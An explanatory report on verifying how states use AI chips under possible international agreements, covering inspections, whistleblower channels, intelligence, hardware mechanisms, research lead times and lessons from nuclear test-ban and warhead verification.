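# AI compute verification mechanisms that need early research and development

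## What must AI compute verification establish, and what can already be checked?

AI compute verification means checking how another party uses its AI chips. Governments or companies might need it if they agree to limit or report some of their AI development, because a party that keeps the agreement while its rival secretly breaks it can end up weaker and no safer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Ben Harack of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and co-authors, argues that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether the parties can verify them.

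An AI chip is a processor that carries out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, in servers connected by fast cables. The data centres need a lot of electricity and cooling. The chips are mainly used for training and inference. Training creates or changes a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Inference runs the finished model to get outputs, such as answers to users' questions. Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the largest runs of that time at roughly 10^25 FLOP.

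Most chips that can run a model can also train one, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) notes in its *Summary*. An operator's claim that a data centre only does inference therefore needs checking.

Verification research concentrates on compute because the other ingredients of AI are hard to monitor. Code, data and ideas are easy to copy and take up almost no space. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that, by contrast, frontier training needs a lot of compute, large clusters are detectable, outsiders can measure compute, and few companies make or own it. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Electricity is also physical and measurable, but it has many other uses. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND,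 that a verifier can account for chips less intrusively than for electricity. Compute is less useful for verifying rules on smaller activities. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that AI research requires relatively few chips, so a secret research group would leave much less to find than a secret training run.

### An agreement to declare large training runs

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* examines a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and neither would carry out such a run undeclared or unmonitored. Both could keep building AI systems, but each would have warning of what the other was building. The agreement would last only while both governments valued that warning more than their own secrecy. A government that believed a large enough lead in AI would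 be decisive would have little reason to join.

No such agreement exists. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

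Researchers borrow two terms from computer security for the parties to a check. The prover operates the chips and makes claims about their use, and the verifier checks those claims. Under the US–China agreement each country would be both. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task according to the ways in which a prover could cheat:

- The prover could lie about a declared workload, meaning a job run on the chips. It might declare one model and train another. The verifier has to confirm that the declared code and data really produced the declared results and, if the agreement sets conditions such as safety tests, that the workload meets them.
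- The prover could run something unreported in a data centre that the verifier knows about. The verifier has to account for nearly all of that facility's computing time.
- The prover could use chips that the verifier does not know about, in one secret building or scattered across many. The verifier has to establish that no large hidden stock exists.

If the verifier succeeds in all of this, no room remains for a large secret run. For example, a hypothetical known data centre with 10,000 chips running for 90 days would supply 21.6 million chip-hours. If the verifier could confirm workloads that used 15 million, the operator could have used the other 6.6 million to run every chip on something else for almost four weeks.

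A sensible violator will use the method least likely to be detected, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance of detecting that method. A verifier who would catch 90% of false declarations and 90% of unreported jobs, but only 20% of hidden data centres, should expect to catch about 20% of determined violators. Small violations of different kinds could also add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check lower than the agreement's own threshold, for instance at half. Their scheme covers only large-scale use, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Smaller jobs could fall within the margin of error and go undetected.

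### Who might be lying

In ordinary regulation, a government can rely on third parties. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an arrangement in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company renting out the chips confirms the notification before granting access. This is a good check as long as the cloud company has no stake in any deception.

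Verification between rival states may have to withstand a coordinated government effort to cheat. Baker and colleagues assume that hardware designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and AI developers may all collude against the verifier as part of such an effort. Under that assumption, most of the usual evidence can't be trusted, because the designer may have rigged a chip's performance counters and the cloud company may have falsified its logs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also treats well-resourced states as the main adversary. This standard is often higher than domestic law needs, since companies tend to be less willing than states to break the rules. It seems about right for the US and China, since a government that wanted to hide a training run would go to a lot of trouble to do so.

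Verification also poses a risk to the prover, because an inspector or a monitoring device could extract model weights and training methods, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. A War on the Rocks article centres on this problem, arguing that every additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. A workable check has to satisfy a suspicious verifier without giving it access to the prover's technology.

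Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers, or sets of methods, that could meet these demands. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use equipment outside the chips, with one relying on network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data passing through a cable, and the other on sensors that measure quantities such as power draw. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A complete layer could in principle detect every kind of cheating on its own, so a violator facing several would have to evade all of them. The layers that depend on people need the least preparation. Inspections and cameras, which the RAND paper mostly treats as supporting measures, could also start early.

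### Inspections, chip counts and cameras

Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to check that declared chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart judge that states could begin this immediately if they granted each other access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection "currently deployable", but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The paper also cites a stricter auditing standard, with short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, which its proposers consider not yet feasible.

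Cameras can cover some of the time between visits. Data centres already have them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has long used cameras that reveal tampering. AMC Insights (2026), an analysis of past inspection regimes from Uppsala University, found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. It predicts that AI verification will follow the same pattern, relying mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backup. Inspectors might also examine a data centre during construction, as the IAEA does with nuclear facilities, to rule out hidden rooms.

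Inspectors can establish that 10,000 chips are in a building by counting them, but a count doesn't show what the chips computed last month. Wasil and colleagues think that inspections could detect an unauthorised training run only if the chips also kept some form of activity log. So in the US–China case, inspectors could notice chips going missing and give verifiers a total to compare with declared use, but they would have trouble confirming that the declared use was accurate.

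Counting chips at known sites also doesn't reveal unknown sites. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Groups of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a prohibited run. Baker and colleagues also doubt that searches would find hidden clusters, which a state could put underground or underwater. The two papers disagree about inspection less than they seem to, because Scher and Thiergart are optimistic about declared sites, where physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist, while Baker and colleagues' doubts concern undeclared ones.

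### Whistleblowers and interviews

A large secret project needs staff, who could reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical papers for three prominent models from 2023 and 2024, and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many people who build and maintain data centres or work for suppliers, and who would be the first to notice an unreported facility.

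Encrypted email is a poor channel for such people if their own government watches them, since it may have cameras in their offices and hidden access to their computers. The RAND paper therefore proposes that the prover regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier secures. Every visit would last the same time, so that a person with something to report would not stand out. During the visit, an employee could read the parts of the prover's declaration that concern their own work, on a computer that both sides supervise, and tell the verifier if something was false. The verifier would not see the text. It would take away only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, to confirm that the prover had made the same declaration elsewhere.

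Financial rewards may encourage whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite Merrill Lynch, which settled for $415 million in 2016 after three people exposed its misuse of customer funds. Their awards came to $83 million. This precedent applies less well to secret national projects. The three whistleblowers had the state's protection when they reported a company, but a Chinese or American engineer who exposed such a project would be reporting the state itself and might need asylum more than a reward.

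Interviews work even on employees who do not intend to reveal anything, because inspectors ask many people about the same work and look for answers that conflict with each other or with the declaration. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility, and adds that better lie detection would make interviews more credible. Baker and colleagues agree that it would, but decline to recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

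Both methods get weaker as fewer people know the secret. A government could confine a violation to a small, well-vetted group, keep that group under surveillance and tell everyone else as little as possible. Automation makes this easier, because a secret project needs fewer engineers as AI systems take over more engineering and research. The project would still need some people, including managers, construction crews and maintenance staff, but nobody has good evidence on how often such people would speak up against a determined state.

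### National intelligence

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the prover's cooperation by recruiting sources, intercepting communications, breaking into networks and photographing sites from space. Since the 1970s, arms control agreements, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, have protected some of this work by allowing each side to use "national technical means", such as satellites, and forbidding the other to interfere with them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty text, uses similar language for AI.

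Wasil and colleagues pair the main sources of information with ways to evade them:

| Source | What it might reveal | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Cooling equipment, waste heat | Build underground; pump heat into a large body of water |
| Energy monitoring | Power use typical of a large cluster | Mask the load; put the data centre inside a power plant |
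| Customs records | Chip imports beyond what declared sites need | Use domestic or older chips |
| Financial records | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |

Each evasion costs money and involves more people, which creates more chances for a leak. A state that hides a data centre under water, for example, may have to hire one of the few firms that can build one. Intelligence is best suited to finding hidden facilities. It is less dependable for checking whether a run was declared accurately, which would require a source inside the project or access to its computers. Third countries also have difficulty checking an intelligence agency's claims, though they might take some comfort from knowing that Washington and Beijing have strong reasons to watch each other closely.

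### What is not ready

Inspectors, employees and spies rarely supply direct evidence of what a chip computed. The technical layers of verification should supply it, and a few parts of them already exist. Confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips, hides data from the machine's operator and attests to which code is running. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined ran mutually inspected code on private data without exposing the data to one another. Harack considers this good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a serious attempt by the United States or China to break it. For the narrower purpose of enforcing chip export controls, Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists checks that governments could implement in about a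 year.

Most of the rest is further off. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they had examined needed years of research and development first. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, still describes mechanisms of varying maturity that require more research and testing. Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could get around both the on-chip features and the external devices until that work makes substantial progress. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for hardware-based verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars, for production at scale, to total impossibility.

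## Why does the time needed to prepare a verification tool matter?

Governments can send inspectors into a data centre soon after they agree to do so, but they can't install a verification device until someone has designed it. Scher and Thiergart ask which verification mechanisms governments could put in place quickly if they had the political will, and which need a lot of work in advance. They name six that need an early start: FlexHEGs (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), which use secure processors in tamper-resistant enclosures to check or limit what an AI chip does; a data centre that both sides trust, where a verifier could re-run some of the prover's workloads; tracking and centralising existing AI chips; tracking and centralising the chip supply chain; chips that can run models but not train them; and security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights. Tracking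 needs little new technology but gets harder as chips spread to more owners, while most of the others need years of engineering.

### Where the time goes

A mechanism's lead time is the time from starting work on it to having it installed widely enough to rely on. For a new device, the lead time has roughly four stages.

In the first, researchers design the tool and build a prototype that runs on real AI hardware. Most promising verification technologies have no working prototype yet, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. They estimate that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and call that count optimistic.

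Adversarial testing comes next. Skilled attackers try to defeat the prototype, for example by opening its enclosure, extracting its secret keys or feeding it false readings. If they succeed, the design goes back to the researchers, so nobody can predict how long this stage will last. A factory then mass-produces the device. Finally, technicians attach it to machines already in use or, if the mechanism is part of a new chip, data centre owners gradually replace their old chips. The verifier can't rely on the device until it covers most of the prover's compute, because a violator would use the part without it.

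Much of the lead time for a verification tool goes to steps that must happen in order, so extra money or staff does little to shorten it. Attackers can't test a prototype before it exists, and a factory can't mass-produce a design that is still changing. Ten teams could explore ten designs at once, which would make it more likely that one works, but that design would still have to go through every later stage.

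Money shortens some delays. IFP considers access to hardware a major bottleneck for prototypes, since one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million. A funder could remove that obstacle fairly quickly. Funding is less help in building trust between rivals. If a verifier will re-run secret workloads in a shared data centre, both sides need to be confident that no company in the supply chain has hidden a weakness in the equipment. Scher and Thiergart think reaching this confidence might take years of collaboration, and each side has to do its own share of the work.

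Suppose a device needs 18 months of research, then six months each for adversarial testing, manufacture and installation, for a total of 36 months. Suppose also that a serious AI accident persuades the United States and China to negotiate, and that they reach an agreement a year later. If engineers start work on the day of the accident, the device will be ready two years after the agreement. A generous budget might cut the research to 12 months, but the device would still take 30 months and arrive 18 months after the agreement. Without the extra money, engineers would need to start two years before the accident to have the device ready for the signing.

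A government in a hurry could overlap some stages, for instance by ordering parts before testing is finished. It would then risk installing thousands of devices before testers find a flaw in them. A flawed device can be worse than none, because a prover who knows about the flaw can cheat while the verifier believes the prover is complying.

These timings are invented, and published estimates vary a lot. Scher and Thiergart expect adding secure processors to existing chips or servers to take one to three years, and new chips with stronger security to take two to five. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that equipment outside the chips might need as little as several months of focused effort. If that is right, governments could wait for a crisis and still have some tools by the time they signed an agreement. But the same report says many questions remain about installing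 such equipment at scale, and it rates rules on data centre computation as unverifiable today and verifiable only after five years of serious effort.

### What negotiators can choose from

Delay matters most if not having the tool changes what governments can agree to. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI research, which AI systems carry out largely by themselves. IFP warns that without better verification technology, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing". It argues that a government wanting a reliable international agreement today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres.

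The agreement to declare large training runs shows why. With tools that distinguish one workload from another, the two countries could limit the largest runs and leave everything else alone, including the inference that serves ordinary users. Without such tools, negotiators have cruder options:

- They could shut data centres down. This is fairly easy to check, since a data centre that draws no power isn't computing anything, but it also stops all the permitted work.
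- They could let each other's inspectors see almost everything, which exposes model weights and training methods.
- They could sign anyway and depend on intelligence agencies, which are better at finding hidden facilities than at checking what a known facility computed.
- They could give up on an agreement.

A government that would accept a narrow limit might refuse all of these. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, by tomsmilton, quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, as wishing for a slower timeline. But Amodei said that rival countries were building the same technology, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" for both to slow down.

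Negotiators could also sign the agreement first and install the devices later, with the limits taking effect once the devices are working. In the example above, this would leave a gap of 18 months to two years in which the parties would have either no limits or limits they could check only by intrusive means. That gap may be tolerable if the danger is distant, but the parties in the example are negotiating because an accident has already happened.

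However, good tools do not make governments want an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that AI computation will remain largely unverifiable unless states find the political will to build and install the tools. A government that believes it can win an AI race won't sign just because a device is ready, and one that is frightened enough may accept a shutdown without any device. Readiness makes a difference for governments in between. Nobody knows how many crises would leave governments in that position, but nuclear arms control provides some evidence that verification research can change what they are willing to sign.

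### Could inspectors replace the technology?

Some people think governments already have the verification tools they need. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around the data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. AI systems could help them search this material. To rule out hidden projects, auditors would compare the compute at known sites with the major chip makers' production and sales records, and also check satellite images and electricity data.

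AI companies already log much of what their staff and chips do, so none of this requires a new invention. This approach could also support quite detailed rules. For example, inspectors could look at the jobs using the most compute and check whether they are part of an attempt to automate AI research.

The drawback is that inspectors see the company's secrets. AI Frontiers accepts this but argues that little would change, because rivals can already bribe insiders, hack into networks and hire away staff. This underrates how much more access an inspector has than a spy. A spy gets part of the information, takes risks to get it and may lose access when the company improves its security, whereas an inspector with the right to read every code repository gets nearly all of it, and the company has to keep allowing access. The country that is ahead would also give away more than it received, so it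 would have more reason to refuse inspections.

AI Frontiers compares its proposal with the inspections in which Russians and Americans counted warheads at each other's bases. Inspecting an AI company could reveal more than a warhead count does, because an inspector who reads the company's code may learn how to build the model. Governments may be even less willing than private companies to allow whole-lab inspection of their own projects, including those at intelligence agencies. *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for secret work and that future treaties may have to cover it.

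Company logs are useful evidence if a company is hiding something from its government, or if a few employees are hiding something from the company. They are less useful if the whole state is cooperating to deceive the inspectors, which Baker and colleagues treat as the case to plan for. On-site inspectors would make such a deception harder because they could compare the logs with what they saw and heard, but they still couldn't observe what was happening inside the chips.

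Combining access with technology can also reduce how much of each is needed. In one of Scher and Thiergart's proposals, inspectors would have temporary access to code while sensors recorded a data centre's power draw or network traffic. The inspectors would confirm which workload was running, and a computer would learn the pattern that each permitted workload produced. The inspectors could then leave while the sensors kept recording. They would ask to see code again only if the measurements matched no approved pattern or the operator introduced a new type of workload. To reduce leaks, the inspectors might have to live on site for a time with limited contact with home. If AI was advancing quickly, the secrets they had seen could be obsolete within months or a couple of years.

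AI Frontiers also expects the two countries to develop better technology, but during the slowdown rather than before it. That could work, but only if both governments accept very broad access at the start and tolerate it until the devices are ready, which would take 30 to 36 months in the earlier example if work began at the signing. Earlier research would shorten that period or let the countries begin with less access. The objection therefore shows that an agreement need not wait for new devices, but not that work on those devices can be delayed.

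### Could AI shorten the work?

AI systems increasingly do research themselves, so a government might expect a project that takes three years today to take much less time later. The best measurement of this effect is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI use, though with a lot of uncertainty. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

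A doubling is a big effect. It is also much smaller than the effect that individual employees notice. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree. A verification project would probably show a similar gap, because AI would speed up some of its stages much more than others:

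| Stage | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Writing software, designing circuits, simulating attacks | Experiments on real AI servers |
| Adversarial testing | Searching code for flaws, suggesting attacks | Opening and probing devices, each side's own review |
| Manufacture | Planning production, spotting defects | Making and assembling the parts |
| Installation | Scheduling, checking records | Visiting data centres, waiting for owners to replace old chips |

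If AI doubled the speed of research in the 36-month example, research would take nine months instead of 18, and the whole project would take 27 months. If AI reduced research time to zero, the other three stages would still take 18 months, so a project that began on the day of the accident would finish six months after the agreement. AI might also speed up testing, but it would help attackers find new ways around the device, and the design could then need more work.

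Faster AI research could also make the crisis happen sooner. If work on the device starts now, the accident happens in three years and the agreement follows a year later, then at today's pace the device is ready 12 months before it is needed. If AI halves both the research time and the wait for the accident, the device takes 27 months but the agreement comes after only 30, so the margin shrinks to three months. This example isn't a forecast, but it shows that faster AI research can leave less time to spare even when it speeds up work on the device.

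IFP cites leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic who estimate that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. A 36-month project that began in December 2026 would end after that date, in December 2029.

Better algorithms would also add to the engineers' work. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that required 10,000 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. Automated research could speed up this decline. A verifier might then have to cover smaller data centres as well as large ones, which would mean manufacturing and installing more devices.

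It is also unclear how much of Anthropic's gain would carry over to verification. Anthropic has plenty of chips, early access to its own best models and staff who know how to use them. The estimate also relies on Anthropic's own benchmark index, which measures tasks whose results are easy to check. Part of verification research, including much of its software, is also easy to check, but it is much harder to check whether a device will withstand a hostile state for years. Still, a field of about 50 people has a lot to gain from AI researchers if someone gives it the models and hardware.

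It makes sense to postpone work that AI will soon do cheaply and that nothing else depends on, such as improving the software that analyses sensor readings. But the prospect of faster research doesn't justify postponing decisions about what goes into the hardware, because factories and installers can't begin without them.

### Could the research be wasted?

A government that pays for verification tools now doesn't know which rules it will have to verify. A future agreement might restrict training, inference or automated AI research, or might never be reached.

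Some of the work would be useful for nearly any agreement. An enclosure that reveals tampering could protect many kinds of monitoring equipment, and a data centre that both sides trust could re-run training or inference jobs. Many details can also wait. If negotiators moved a threshold for training runs from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the verifier might only have to change a number in its software. To reduce the guesswork, IFP recommends asking governments and AI companies which agreements they might want, then having research teams practise on mock versions of those agreements.

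Verification tools also have uses without a treaty. Scher and Thiergart point out that many would help a government regulate its own companies. IFP suggests that companies could prove to one another that they don't train their models on dangerous virology data, without revealing what they do train on. IFP also recommends only policies that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. It estimates that an ideal cluster of chips for building prototypes would cost perhaps tens of millions of dollars. That is a modest price for a government, even if there is a good chance it will never use the results.

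This reply is weaker for tools that suit only one kind of rule. Chips that can't train a model would be valuable under an agreement that limited training and allowed inference, but would do little for an agreement about inference. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the danger may come from inference, since the size of a training run is a very imperfect measure of risk. They also warn that investment in AI chips in general could speed up dangerous AI development, although they consider specialised chips a safer investment. In such a small field, people may also be scarcer than money, and a team that spent three years on a chip nobody needed could have spent them on equipment for existing data centres.

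## What does nuclear arms control show about starting verification research early?

Governments have paid for verification research without knowing whether a treaty would follow. Scientists spent years on ways to detect secret nuclear tests before governments signed a partial test ban in 1963 and a comprehensive one in 1996. Others have worked since the late 1980s on devices to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine, but no treaty uses them yet. The research may not have made the test bans possible, since governments might have signed them without it.

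### The partial test ban of 1963

In September 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, the first underground nuclear explosion to keep all its radioactive products below the surface. Without debris in the air, other countries could detect such a test only from seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that US officials first announced that instruments had detected Rainier no more than 400 km away. After scientists objected, they corrected the distance to 3,700 km, based on a recording in Alaska. But that recording showed many other signals of about the same size over 24 hours.

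Experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in July 1958 and generally agreed that instruments could easily detect explosions in the atmosphere and the oceans. For underground tests, the British delegation proposed 160 to 170 stations, each with about ten seismic sensors. Even that network, which nobody ever built, would have failed to identify about 10% of the earthquakes that matched the strength of a five-kiloton explosion (equal to 5,000 tons of TNT). Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of these events. The Soviet Union expected about 20 such events a year and the United States about 100.

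The two countries then argued for years about how many visits to allow. These were their positions on yearly inspections of Soviet territory:

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | About 30 over seven years | 2 or 3, with hints of withdrawal |
| July 1963 | 0, if the ban left out underground tests | 0 |

A chronology in TIME lists the offers from 1960 and February 1963, and a newspaper report from the time, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, describes the April compromise. The Soviet government had withdrawn its offer once before, in November 1961, saying the West wanted inspections only to send in "NATO spies".

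Suppose that 20 seismic events in the Soviet Union went unexplained in a year and that one of them was a nuclear test. Seven random inspections would have had a 35% chance of finding it, and three would have had a 15% chance. Governments could use seismology to estimate these chances, but not to decide which was good enough. Mark Daley points out in War on the Rocks that the number of inspections each side wanted was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. Even within the Kennedy administration, officials disagreed about the number, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of the US diplomatic record.

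On 15 July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American and British negotiators that he would allow no inspections. The American negotiator reported that there was "obviously no use arguing point" (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*). The two Western governments still preferred a complete test ban, but said they would accept one that covered only the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans and required no inspections. ADST (2016), an oral history project on American diplomacy, notes that the three countries signed this limited ban 21 days after the Moscow talks opened.

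By then the United States had been working on better detection for almost four years. The Defense Department began the research that became Project Vela on 2 September 1959, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). Vela's goals were to detect smaller explosions, tell them apart from earthquakes and develop methods of on-site inspection. No treaty existed in 1959, but Sandia Lab News notes that verification had clearly been a major sticking point at Geneva the year before, so the researchers had a good idea of what negotiators needed.

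In May 1960 the US president announced a large expansion of the seismic work, which was supposed to bring a marked improvement within two years. Yearly spending on it rose from about $10 million to about $66 million. *Vela*, a page by DARPA, the defence research agency that ran the programme, lists satellites that watched for explosions in the atmosphere and a worldwide network of standardised seismographs among the results. By 1970 the seismology had cost $202 million, very roughly $2 billion in today's prices, not counting the satellites. IFP recommends that DARPA now fund research on AI verification.

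Vela's seismology research contributed little to the 1963 treaty. The treaty mostly banned tests in places where the experts of 1958 already expected to detect them, and it left out underground tests, which seismologists were still learning to identify. Vela's satellites were more useful because they could help check for the tests that the treaty banned.

Better seismology seems to have made the United States less demanding about verification. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, argued in March 1963 that the United States had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed few inspections by asking for only seven. The head of the US delegation had said that international control stations might become unnecessary, though the administration quickly disowned the remark. But once Khrushchev had refused all inspections, only a method that made them unnecessary could have saved the complete ban, and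 four years of well-funded research had not produced one.

It is also unclear whether perfect detection would have been enough, because doubts about verification were not the only obstacle to a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union observed a testing moratorium from 1958 with no agreed verification, and it held for nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) finds that doubts about verification hampered the treaty talks during that period, but so did domestic pressure to resume testing and each side's wish to win over world opinion.

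### The comprehensive ban of 1996

Seismology kept improving after 1963. Console describes a 1969 study in which seismologists from ten countries concluded that they could easily detect underground explosions of ten kilotons or more anywhere in the world. They could detect explosions of one to ten kilotons in most regions, but smaller ones remained hard to detect, especially if a country muffled them.

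Experts met from time to time at the disarmament talks in Geneva. After a meeting in July 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never lead to a working system. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate, and on 22 July 1976 the negotiating committee created one, the Group of Scientific Experts. Participants from 27 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, attended its early sessions. The group's task was to design a global network of seismic stations, the links between them and the centres that would analyse the data.

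The group ran three large trials, mostly using natural earthquakes:

- In 1984, stations sent short summaries of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, mainly over links that belonged to the world's weather services.
- In 1991, they also sent full recordings over faster links. Experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results.
- From January 1995 to February 2000, the group tested a prototype of a single international data centre. Its 1994 plan called for 58 primary stations and 93 auxiliary ones.

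Some of this could not have gone much faster. Console writes that the technology of the late 1970s severely limited what the group could test. The group first exchanged data by telex at about 80 bits per second, which was far too slow to send full recordings, so the seismologists had to wait for communications to improve.

For most of this time no one was negotiating a comprehensive ban. The Geneva conference did not give a committee that job until the 1990s. In the mandate, published by the Acronym Institute, the conference asked for an "effectively verifiable" treaty and told the negotiators to take the group's work into account. The treaty opened for signature in September 1996, twenty years after the group's first session and during its third trial.

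This is the strongest nuclear case for early research. The political opening came after the Cold War and wasn't the scientists' doing, but by then the negotiators had a tested design and a group of specialists from rival countries who had worked together for years. If the group had started only when the negotiations did, the treaty would probably have come later or had a much vaguer monitoring system. We can't be sure, since governments that badly wanted a ban might have signed first and built the monitoring network afterwards.

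The research also needed money through long periods when nobody expected a treaty soon. The US budget for seismic research fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979. A later Air Force programme for universities gave out $3.3 million a year from 1993 to 1996. It had funding trouble every year, and the National Research Council reports that many leading seismologists chose not to take part. A field as small as AI verification could lose much of its expertise in a similar funding gap.

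Twenty years of preparation gave governments a good way to detect nuclear tests, but the comprehensive ban is still not in force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The monitoring network operates anyway. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), which has the same lead author as the RAND paper, describes a network of 300 sensor stations with no known major failures. But the treaty's on-site inspections can't begin until it takes effect.

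### Checking warheads without seeing inside them

If countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, an inspector will want to know that a sealed container holds a real one. Warheads give off radiation, so a detector can check this, but detailed readings could reveal how the weapon works. Since around 1990, researchers have tried to solve this problem with an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation, hides the readings and shows only a green or red light. Checking AI workloads without exposing a company's models is much the same problem.

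From September 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked in the Trilateral Initiative on ways for the IAEA to permanently monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) lists the three things the initiative's device had to check: that plutonium was present, that there was at most one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239 (which indicates weapons material), and that the mass exceeded an agreed minimum. The experts built and demonstrated a prototype, but they didn't try to prove that the plutonium came from a warhead.

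Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that Russia and the United States were close to settling a model verification agreement by November 2001. He blames the new Bush and Putin administrations for halting the project. The joint working group's final report said it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the verification.

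That conclusion was too generous, because the technical work was unfinished when politics ended the project. Cliff and colleagues report that the project had not settled the basic question of how an inspector could know that nobody had tampered with the equipment. If the IAEA built the device, the two countries might need up to 18 months to review it. The working group preferred to have the countries build several copies, so that the IAEA could take one away for examination and seal the others. The governments also disagreed about what to submit. The Americans wanted to submit whole plutonium cores, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first.

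The United Kingdom and Norway began working on the problem in 2007. They couldn't use a real warhead because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other states acquire weapons. Their first prototypes checked a mock bomb for cobalt-60, a substitute that revealed no weapon design. A later version could confirm the presence of weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. The two governments' *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) called this version a research tool and said that using it in real inspections would be challenging. Delegates at their 2011 workshop had widely agreed that equipment both sides could trust still needed major development.

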